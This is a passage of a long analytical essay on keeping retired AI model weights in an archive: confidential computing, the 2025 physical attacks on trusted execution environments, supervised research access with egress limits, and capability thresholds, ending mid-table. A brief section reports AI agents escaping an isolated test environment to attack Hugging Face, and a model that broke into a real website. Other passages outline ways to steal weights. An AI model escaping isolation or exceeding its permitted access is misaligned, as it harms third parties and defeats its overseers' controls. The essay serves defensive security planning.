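Cryptographers can calculate directly on encrypted data, but their methods are far too slow for language models. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidential LLM Inference* that one such method, homomorphic encryption, can take up to 10,000 times as long as ordinary calculation. At that rate, an answer that normally takes a second would take almost three hours.

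Chip makers sell a faster alternative called confidential computing. It still decrypts the weights, but only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that the machine's operator cannot read. Intel's and AMD's current versions for servers, TDX and SEV-SNP, each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. NVIDIA offers a matching mode on its recent GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's calculations.

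### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a closed model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular. The two companies had in mind a developer that serves its model from someone else's cloud, but an archive could follow the same steps:

1. The custodian copies the encrypted weights to the machine and starts the protected environment. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with a key that the operating system never holds. The GPU starts in confidential mode, with encrypted traffic between the two chips.
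2. The processor calculates hashes of the software it has loaded and signs a report of them with a key built into the chip. The GPU signs a report too. This process is attestation. The processor's report includes a new public key that the environment has just generated.
3. A key service, on a separate machine, checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and that the hashes match software it has approved.
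4. If they do, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it over. Only the environment has the private key that opens it.
5. The software in the environment decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPU and starts answering questions.

The custodian can still switch the machine off or delete the files, but in principle cannot read the model.

Companies already sell systems of this kind. The model developer Cohere describes one in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. An NVIDIA reference design is closer to an archive, because the model runs on a customer's premises while its developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. If the customer were a university, this would be an escrow deposit that researchers could use.

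Whoever controls the key service can decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who took over the developer's cloud administrator account could do this with a simple edit to the rule for releasing keys. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service disconnected until someone needs it. That would be inconvenient for a commercial service but easy for an archive that runs a few experiments a year.

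An archive could also combine this hardware with a split key. Each shareholder would check the attestation report and send a share directly into the protected environment, so that no person or ordinary machine ever held the whole key. This would protect the key while it is in use, which secret sharing alone does not do. But the shareholders would all rely on the same report, so a convincing forgery would deceive them all, and requiring three shares out of five would then give no extra protection.

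For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key to be generated and stored inside the trusted execution environment. An archive that followed this literally could lose a model if a machine broke down, so it would need a way to recover the key on new hardware.

### Checking the software inside

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. The program inside the environment handles the weights in readable form, so a bug or hidden code could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the parties to share the source code so that each can audit it. They also recommend a build process that produces an identical program every time, so each party can confirm that the running program matches the code it audited.

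The key service must also stop accepting programs with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker could load an old, faulty version, obtain a genuine report and receive the key.

These rules are better suited to experiments that only send questions and record answers, because an archive could audit one program and use it for years, perhaps with many models. White-box experiments need new code that works directly with the decrypted weights. Even a small change to that code produces a different hash, so someone has to review and approve each version. The archive could instead approve a general program that runs whatever code researchers supply, but the report would not cover that code, which could still leak the weights unless the archive limited what left the machine.

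Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude fine-tuning, interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) and backups from the scope of their design. They note that an insecure backup may defeat the protection altogether.

### How much slower models run

Published slowdowns range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. Chrapek and colleagues tested Intel processors without a GPU, and then NVIDIA's H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a cloud machine with a single H100 for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used NVIDIA's newer B200 for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits from good results, but they published the bad ones too.

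| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors, no GPU | Llama 2 | 5–11% on one processor, 12–24% across two |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language model inference | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, ten requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B, five requests a second | 17% |
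| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | 1.5–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models of just over 40 billion parameters | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report larger losses, of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. Users also waited 22% longer for the first word from Mistral and 28% longer from Qwen. The machine ran without Secure Boot, a standard safeguard, so these figures may not hold for a fully secured machine.

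The GPU's own calculations hardly slow down. According to Asad and Grunseid, the delay comes from encrypted communication. Each instruction sent to the GPU takes at least 12 millionths of a second longer, which adds up when a program sends nearly 200 of them for every step of an answer. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs cuts its speed by 10–18%. The standard software caused the worst result in the table by leaving the GPU idle while copying each new token back to the processor, and a patch removed nearly all of that loss. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on an H200 shrank as the model handled more simultaneous requests and longer inputs.

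A company that loses a third of its throughput needs 50% more machines to serve the same customers, whereas an archive can let its experiments run longer. At the worst rate in the table, an experiment that normally takes ten hours would finish in a little over 16. Loading the weights is about 15 times slower, but filling one B200's memory still takes less than a minute.

However, archives may be nearer the slow end of the range. To reproduce an old result exactly, an archive would want to keep the model's original software, which may lack the patches that made the fast results possible. None of these studies spread a model across several machines, either. Eight B200s hold about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so a frontier model of several terabytes would need more than one machine, and the archive would also have to protect the traffic between them.

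NVIDIA also disables detailed performance monitoring in confidential mode, because it could reveal the contents of protected memory. This makes it harder for engineers to speed up a model, but it matters less to researchers who study the model's internal values, since approved code inside the environment can read those directly.

### The physical attacks of 2025

The benchmarks measure the overhead of the protection but don't test its strength. In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks that broke it. In each attack, the researchers had physical access to a server and placed a small device between the processor and its memory.

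| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

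Battering RAM leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues at the University of Birmingham. The other two attacks came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek reported that WireTap's equipment was second-hand, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* says the researchers had the key within 45 minutes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

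*TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way server processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn about the data without the key. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up that protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

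This kind of leak can expose model weights as well as keys. A timeline on the personal site Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory.

Losing an attestation key is more serious for an archive than losing some data from one server. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine that the attestation system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports that software was running inside a protected environment. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them run unprotected GPU work that appeared to be protected.

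A key service that trusted such a report would send the decryption key for the weights to an ordinary machine under the attacker's control. The attacker would also need the encrypted file, but might not need physical access to the archive. If the service accepted any genuine Intel chip, the attacker could use a server they had bought.

### How the chip makers replied

Neither Intel nor AMD disputed the results. Intel's notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also states that the company's design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are indirect leaks through clues such as timing.

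This position is reasonable for products built for large data centres, where customers can rely on the cloud company to guard the building. But the makers offer no protection against physical attacks by a custodian that keeps the server in its own building. An archive also cannot reach SL4 just by buying these products because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's standard for that level includes protection against physical attacks on the trusted execution environment.

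A full repair would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Operators can still restrict which machines receive secrets, for example by requiring proof of a machine's location. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. They examine two schemes for proving that a machine is in a known provider's facility and conclude that neither is enough by itself.

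Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the key service accepts only particular processors known to be in secure places. This suits an archive, which might own only two or three machines that an inspector could visit and list. The list should include the GPUs, because the researchers borrowed a GPU's attestation from another computer. An attacker with a server elsewhere would then get nothing from the key service, but someone who could open one of the listed machines might still extract its key.

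### Old models on old hardware

An archive may want to keep a model usable for decades, much longer than a processor is likely to stay secure. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) studied Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, and extracted the secret from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with this secret can forge an attestation report for any version of the chip's firmware, so a machine running old, vulnerable firmware can appear fully updated.

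The attack uses only software. It requires complete control of the host machine and the ability to replace its firmware, which server administrators can often do remotely. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against an attacker with this level of access, so on Milan it no longer reliably stops even a remote intruder.

The attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, in code built permanently into the chip. In April 2026, AMD told the researchers that one of its experts saw no need for action because the attack depended on this known flaw. AMD has issued updates for other recent software attacks, such as Fabricked and StackWarp, according to Shen and Qin. Intel warns in its notice that products past the end of their servicing period may no longer receive security updates.

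The key service can withhold keys from a generation of chips whose security has been broken. The archive must then buy newer machines and get the old model working on them. NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode, the H100, shipped in 2023, so models that originally ran on older GPUs must move to newer hardware anyway to get this protection.

Moving a model to different hardware can change its answers slightly, because different chips may round numbers differently. This should rarely matter when researchers compare how often a model behaves a certain way over hundreds of answers, but it could matter a great deal when they check whether the model is the original by asking it to repeat old answers word for word. An archive could record a new set of answers while the old and new machines both still work, to show how much the move has changed the model's answers.

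### Signatures and recorded keys

The signatures on attestation reports also won't stay secure indefinitely. AMD's chips sign the reports with elliptic-curve keys, one of the public-key methods in doubt since the warnings of December 2026. Someone who could forge these signatures could fake a report without placing a device in the server or exploiting a flaw in the processor. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed broken cryptography among the risks of the whole approach.

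An archive can protect itself against forgery by switching the key service to new signature methods in time, although it may have to replace processors that cannot support them.

Each time the key service releases the key to the weights, it encrypts that key with a public key before sending it, so these messages are open to the same "harvest now, decrypt later" attack as the deposit itself. Putting the key service in the same locked room as the server, and linking the two by a cable that connects to nothing else, would prevent an outsider from recording the exchange.

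### Whom it stops, and what guards can add

On hardware that its maker still supports, confidential computing should stop a remote intruder who takes over the host machine. It should also stop the custodian's IT staff, or a cloud company's administrators, if they work only through their accounts. All of them would find only encrypted memory and files. It does not reliably stop a technician who can open the server. KU Leuven gives data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of how an attacker might get physical access.

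The hardware therefore reduces the number of people a developer has to trust, but not to zero. At a university, dozens of people might have administrator accounts or the means to obtain one, while only three or four might have a key to the server room. If the developer does not trust the institution itself, or the government that can give it orders, these products do not solve the problem.

Physical security can prevent many of the attacks that confidential computing does not stop. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better able to resist these attacks. As an invented example, suppose a working archive has a 1% chance each year of losing a model to a remote intruder, and that confidential computing stops nine in ten of these thefts but no physical ones. Suppose also that the yearly chance of theft by physical attack is 1% in an ordinary server room and 0.1%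 in a guarded one. With confidential computing, the total yearly risk would be about 1.1% in the ordinary room and 0.2% in the guarded one.

| Server room | Ordinary hardware | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Guarded | 1.1% | 0.2% |

In this example, either measure alone removes a little under half of the risk, and the two together remove nine tenths. A university that bought the hardware to avoid paying for guards would give up half of the possible reduction.

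The archive would have to guard the server between experiments as well as during them. Someone could fit a device to it while it was switched off and wait for the next release of the key. Locking the server in a cage, inspecting it before each session and never letting anyone open it alone would make that much harder. These precautions are cheaper for two or three servers than for a data centre with thousands. The people who carry them out usually work for the custodian, so a developer that wanted an independent check could send its own inspector to each session.

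The hardware's value also depends on how researchers access the model. If they work in a locked room on a machine with no outside connection, the isolation already keeps out most remote intruders, and confidential computing mainly guards against the custodian's own IT staff. Confidential computing is more useful when researchers connect from other institutions, because the machine holding the readable weights must then accept network traffic.

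## Letting researchers use archived models only inside a secure environment

An archive can let researchers work on a model without giving any of them its files. Researchers use the model on site or over a restricted connection, and take away only results that someone has checked. Meta, by contrast, sent the LLaMA files to every researcher it approved. Hardware that hides the weights can protect them from some of the machine's own operators, but people still have to decide who may use the machine, what they may run and what they may take out.

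### How statistical agencies do it

National statistical agencies have used secure environments for decades, because economists and health researchers need individual tax, wage and census records that the agencies may not publish. The US Census Bureau runs more than 30 research data centres, many of them at universities. To use one, a researcher must submit a proposal, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Anyone who breaks the oath risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The records stay on the Bureau's servers, and the researcher's terminal only displays them.

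Britain's Office for National Statistics describes its approach as the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Researchers take a course and pass a test to gain accreditation. Some work in small secure booths with a camera and a controlled door. Trained staff check every table and chart before it leaves the secure environment. A common rule of thumb is to refuse any figure that describes fewer than about ten people, because a reader might recognise one of them.

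The Luxembourg Income Study, an archive of household surveys from dozens of countries, gives researchers less direct access to its data. They submit a program, the archive runs it on its own computers, and they receive only the results.

Agencies publish little about breaches. The cases they warn new researchers about mostly involve carelessness, such as sharing a password, copying figures from the screen or working where a colleague can see it. The usual penalty is suspension, which can extend to a researcher's whole institution, so colleagues have a reason to remind one another of the rules. These cases are encouraging about honest researchers but are weak evidence about spies, who have much more reason to steal a frontier model than wage records.

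### Structured access and auditing

The equivalent idea in AI is called structured access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, quote an earlier definition of it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", designed to prevent harmful use and copying. They want developers to give each researcher only the access the work requires.

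They reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access researchers need. They sorted access into five kinds: questioning a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, changing its internals, and learning about its training and design. Many tests of a model's abilities and safety required only questioning it, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research often required both reading and changing internal values. Their list of internals includes the model's parameters, which an archive could not let researchers export in bulk because that would amount to handing over the model.

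Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build research APIs with strong security for sufficiently trusted researchers. They also ask developers to keep old versions usable after newer systems appear. If developers did this indefinitely, the APIs would cover retired models.

The more recent *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to check developers' safety and security claims using private information, including model internals and staff interviews. A developer could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper sets out four levels of assurance and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments.

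This proposal mostly excludes retired models because it defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. But its auditors would also examine how a company protects its models from theft. An archive could hire these auditors to inspect its security, even if they never ran an old model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now let outsiders work on their premises. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks.

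*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, gives the fullest account of the terms on which Anthropic granted internal access to six people from METR, a third-party evaluator. The six use Anthropic's hardware and can see roughly what its own risk team sees. They are bound by an enforceable contract and work separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, by default, the architecture of its models. It reasons that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that architecture is easy to leak but seldom relevant to risk.

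An archive could copy most of these terms, but it couldn't copy the last one if it allowed white-box work, because anyone who reads a model's internal values layer by layer learns how many layers it has and how wide they are.

OpenAI followed in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participating organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols. The organisations' access varies. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Goodfire will analyse model internals, which makes its work the closest of the four to the white-box research an archive might host.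 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| Scheme | Access | Security terms | Retired models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API (Bucknall and Trager) | As much as each project needs, including fine-tuning | Trusted researchers, strong information security | Old versions should stay usable |
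| Auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Internals, training processes, records, interviews | Most sensitive material shown on site to part of the team | Mostly outside its definition of frontier systems |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's risk team | Company hardware, separation from other METR staff | Aimed at current risks |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints and training data | Scoped access, pre-approved contacts among staff | Aimed at training and internal use |
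| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with their unedited reasoning, and some internal tests | OpenAI devices, OpenAI approves each person | Aimed at current safety tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | On-site protocols | Aimed at monitoring and debugging training |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | On-site protocols | Aimed at that run |

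These arrangements show that developers will let outsiders handle very sensitive models under supervision. They offer little to a researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment, because the company chooses a few organisations to investigate its current systems. Extending them to retired models would be fairly easy technically, since the offices, devices and contracts already exist.

Critics of OpenAI's scheme want more access than an archive would need to provide. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. An auditor may well need both kinds of access, but a researcher repeating an experiment mainly needs the right model and settings. A former engineer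 might, however, be the only person who remembers an undocumented setting.

### How much data may leave

Model weights are easier to protect than census records in one respect, because they are so large. Someone's income can leak in a single table that is far too small to hold a frontier model. An archive can therefore protect weights with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time.

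A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it out at 1 megabit per second, which is slower than most home internet connections, would take about 93 days. Attentive staff would have time to notice, but if nobody checked during that time, the whole model would be stolen.

Researchers who only need the model's answers can work under a much tighter limit on outgoing data. A million tokens of text take up about 4 megabytes. If no more than that can leave each day, copying out a 1-terabyte weight file would take 250,000 days, or about 685 years.

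A thief could compress the weights before moving them out of the secure environment. Brown and colleagues found that a thief who accepts slow decompression could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little damage to the model.

| Limit | Full file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 4 megabytes a day | 685 years | 43 years | 7 years |

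The tighter limit still gives good protection if it applies to the whole archive rather than to each researcher. If a hundred researchers could each export 4 megabytes a day, thieves who controlled all their accounts could remove the most compressed version in 25 days. The archive could also set a lifetime limit for each model. A limit of 1 gigabyte would allow about 250 million tokens of answers but is only a tenth of the size of the most compressed file.

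The outputs of most behavioural experiments would fit easily. In the follow-up study of emergent misalignment, each model gave 240 answers, which would take up about 0.3 megabytes if they averaged 300 tokens each.

Interpretability research is different. It often starts from activations, the internal values that a model calculates as it processes each token. A model with 96 layers, each 12,288 values wide, produces

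96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.4 megabytes

of activations per token if each value takes two bytes. Those are the published dimensions of GPT-3, and a model with a trillion parameters could well produce more. About 424,000 tokens, the length of a few novels, would fill 1 terabyte. Under a limit of 4 megabytes a day, a researcher could export the activations for fewer than two tokens.

The archive could not simply make an exception for activations. Weights and activations are both long lists of numbers, so a checker would struggle to spot weights disguised as activations. Nobody could run the model from activations alone, but a competitor could use them to train a better imitation of it.

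The analysis therefore has to run inside the secure environment, so that only the results need to leave. For instance, researchers sometimes look for a direction within a layer that corresponds to an idea such as deception. They may need activations from thousands of documents to find one, but the direction itself is 12,288 numbers, or about 25 kilobytes.

Some research tools would still be too large to take out of the secure environment. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into simpler features, and one with 100,000 features would take up about 5 gigabytes for one such layer. The archive would have to store it, and anyone who wanted to check the work would have to go there too.

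An egress limit does not protect small secrets. The key to the encrypted weights is only 32 bytes, so it would fit in a single line of a results table. A thief who obtained the key this way could steal the encrypted file from another custodian, without moving a terabyte through the research environment. Instructions for making a pathogen might fill only a few pages, so they could also pass under the limit. The archive therefore has to keep the key out of researchers' reach and check the content of outgoing data as well as its size.

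### What fine-tuning and custom code add

Fine-tuning creates more files that could be stolen. If researchers retrain all of a model's weights, they produce another file as large as the original, which the archive has to record, guard and eventually delete. The new version may also be more dangerous than the original, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, and a thief might prefer it.

Fine-tuning methods that use less compute leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which may be less than a thousandth the size of the original. A researcher might reasonably ask to take the add-on out of the secure environment. The add-on cannot answer anything by itself, but someone who had already stolen the original weights could use it to remove the model's refusals.

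Custom code adds a different risk because it runs where the weights are readable. A dishonest researcher could use it to hide pieces of the weights in the results. A table of 10,000 numbers, each with four meaningless final digits, can carry about 17 kilobytes of hidden data. Stealing the whole model this way would take some 60 million tables, so small outputs remain fairly safe. More seriously, the code could exploit a software flaw to break out of its own part of the system, where it might gain access to the key, other archived models or the controls on the egress limit.

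The archive can contain such code by running each experiment on a fresh virtual machine that holds one model, has no network connection and is deleted when the session ends. Staff can also read the code before it runs. This is slow because research code rarely works the first time and each fix needs another review, so researchers could debug the program elsewhere on an open-weight model and bring in only the finished version. The Luxembourg approach, in which the archive's staff would run the program and the researcher would have no access to the machine, would suit many of these experiments.

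Experiments on AI agents need further precautions because the model writes and runs its own code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an isolated test environment, but isolation can also fail through an ordinary mistake. OpenAI describes a test by the security company Irregular in which models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. One model then broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. Before each session, archive staff should test the isolation by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

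### The remaining insiders

Letting researchers use a model only inside a secure environment greatly reduces the harm that any one of them can do. In the earlier illustration, sending copies to a thousand people made a leak 63% likely. If the same people worked inside an environment that stopped 99% of attempted leaks, the chance would fall to about 1%. This assumes that the controls fail independently for each person, but a flaw that one researcher discovered might work for many others.

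The archive's own staff are harder to control. They can change an egress limit, approve a suspicious output or walk out with a terabyte drive in a pocket. Two-person approval, locked ports and searches at the door help against a single dishonest employee, but they help less if a government has recruited two employees or if only the person who maintains the system understands it.

Visitors can also improve security. With Anthropic's permission, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An archive could invite similar tests before admitting anyone else.

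### What researchers give up

This protection slows research. Background checks and project approval at a statistical agency can take months, and researchers must then wait for a checker to review each batch of results. An archive that also reviewed code would add another delay. Delays matter less for a retired model than for one about to go on sale, but they can still outlast a student's degree or a research grant.

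Few researchers could use a secure environment. Suppose a centre has ten desks and each replication takes two weeks, so that it completes about 250 projects a year. Dong and colleagues counted 1,348 papers that had lost all their closed models, and repeating one experiment from each would occupy the centre for more than five years. Rules on nationality or security clearance would exclude many researchers, and those far away would have to pay for travel.

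The archive can shorten the queue for on-site desks by setting different access rules for different kinds of research. Vetted researchers who only need to query a model could connect from their own universities under a tight limit on outgoing data, leaving the desks for white-box projects. For the most dangerous models, the archive might still require everyone to come in person.

The custodian also gains power over the research, because it sees each experiment and decides what may leave. A host can use that power in different ways. In October 2026, for example, METR published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or remove any passage. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic removed nothing, even though METR concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards.

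A few weeks later, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which of them depended on hidden evidence, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. That is a serious problem for replication, which is supposed to let others check the evidence.

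Transluce negotiated a partial remedy with OpenAI. OpenAI decides which requests for more access to grant and can ask for redactions, but Transluce may report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its findings. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An archive would need to give researchers a similar right to report refusals and allow fewer reasons for refusing. Its checkers could block an output because it was too large, contained part of the weights or gave dangerous instructions, but not because the developer disliked the result. They should also have a deadline, since a custodian can stop a paper by never replying.

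## Archiving only models below a capability threshold

Guards, encryption and supervised access make weights harder to steal. An outside archive can also limit the damage from a theft by accepting only models that would add little danger if stolen. Under this threshold rule, the developer would keep all its other models on its own systems.

An archive could set a fixed limit and refuse any model whose dangerous abilities exceed it. Alternatively, it could refuse any model more dangerous than the best open-weight model, which attackers can already download. That limit would rise whenever someone released a stronger open-weight model.

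### A fixed limit

Developers already define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability above which they handle a model under stricter rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research), and has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model would remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" in the same three fields.

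Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. A model reaches the company's threshold for AI research if it could achieve two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic clarified in April that "progress" means progress in AI capabilities overall, so a model that doubled each researcher's output would not necessarily reach the threshold.

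The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a precedent for applying such limits to storage. It allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model only if the model's abilities were well below the thresholds or stronger safeguards were in place. An outside archive could accept only models that meet the first condition, since few universities could provide the security that a model above the threshold needs.

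A fixed limit is simple and does not depend on what other companies publish, but it goes out of date. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. An archive that excluded models rated High would never accept that model, even after anyone could download a model that was better at hacking.

Developers also find it hard to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was one of its thresholds at the time. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a new model. A cautious archive would refuse any model whose developer cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold.

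### A moving limit

The moving limit is a direct test of marginal risk. A model qualifies if, in every dangerous field *d*,

A<sub>d</sub> + e<sub>d</sub> ≤ O<sub>d</sub>

where A<sub>d</sub> is the archived model's ability, O<sub>d</sub> is that of the best open-weight model and e<sub>d</sub> is a margin for error. An average across fields would not do, because a model that was ahead only in biology could still be very dangerous.

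Average benchmark scores can be misleading. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics. An archive that looked only at the popular benchmarks might have concluded that a copy of Fable 5 would add almost nothing to what was already public.

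The archive should compare both models as a thief would run them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, did something similar in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by switching off the outer safeguards of the American closed models. Anthropic built Fable 5 on Mythos and added safeguards to keep users away from Mythos's hacking abilities, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). A thief running the weights could leave out any filter that sits outside the model, so the archive would have to assess Fable 5 as if it were Mythos.

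The moving limit can hardly fall, because nobody can recall published weights, but it can stop rising. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. If companies stopped publishing the weights of stronger models, newer closed models might never qualify for archiving.

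### A test case: Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it on 30 November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, is a suitable open-weight model to compare it with. Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*, ranks K3.1 Pro in the top two for intelligence. The evidence below is mostly indirect because it comes from tests of closely related models.

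Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. Sonnet 4.5 scores 147.2 (uncertainty range 144.4 to 153.6), and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 (148.4 to 159.3). The ranges overlap, but Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has since released K3 and K3.1 Pro, so the best open-weight models are very probably ahead of Sonnet 4.5.

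AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of hacking test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and got as far as Opus 4.5 in the simulated attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated attack. An archive that compared Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro only on the short tasks would therefore have accepted Sonnet 4.5 too soon.

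Kimi K3 had settled the matter by July. In the joint test by AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro. Even if that made K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than K3, the comparison would hold, because attackers can still download K3.

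There is much less evidence on biology. AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities. Sonnet 4.5 also scores higher on Epoch's index than Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic designed those protections particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks.

| Field | Sonnet 4.5 | Open-weight models | Does it qualify? |
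|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 147.2 on Epoch's index | Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, and stronger models have followed | Very probably |
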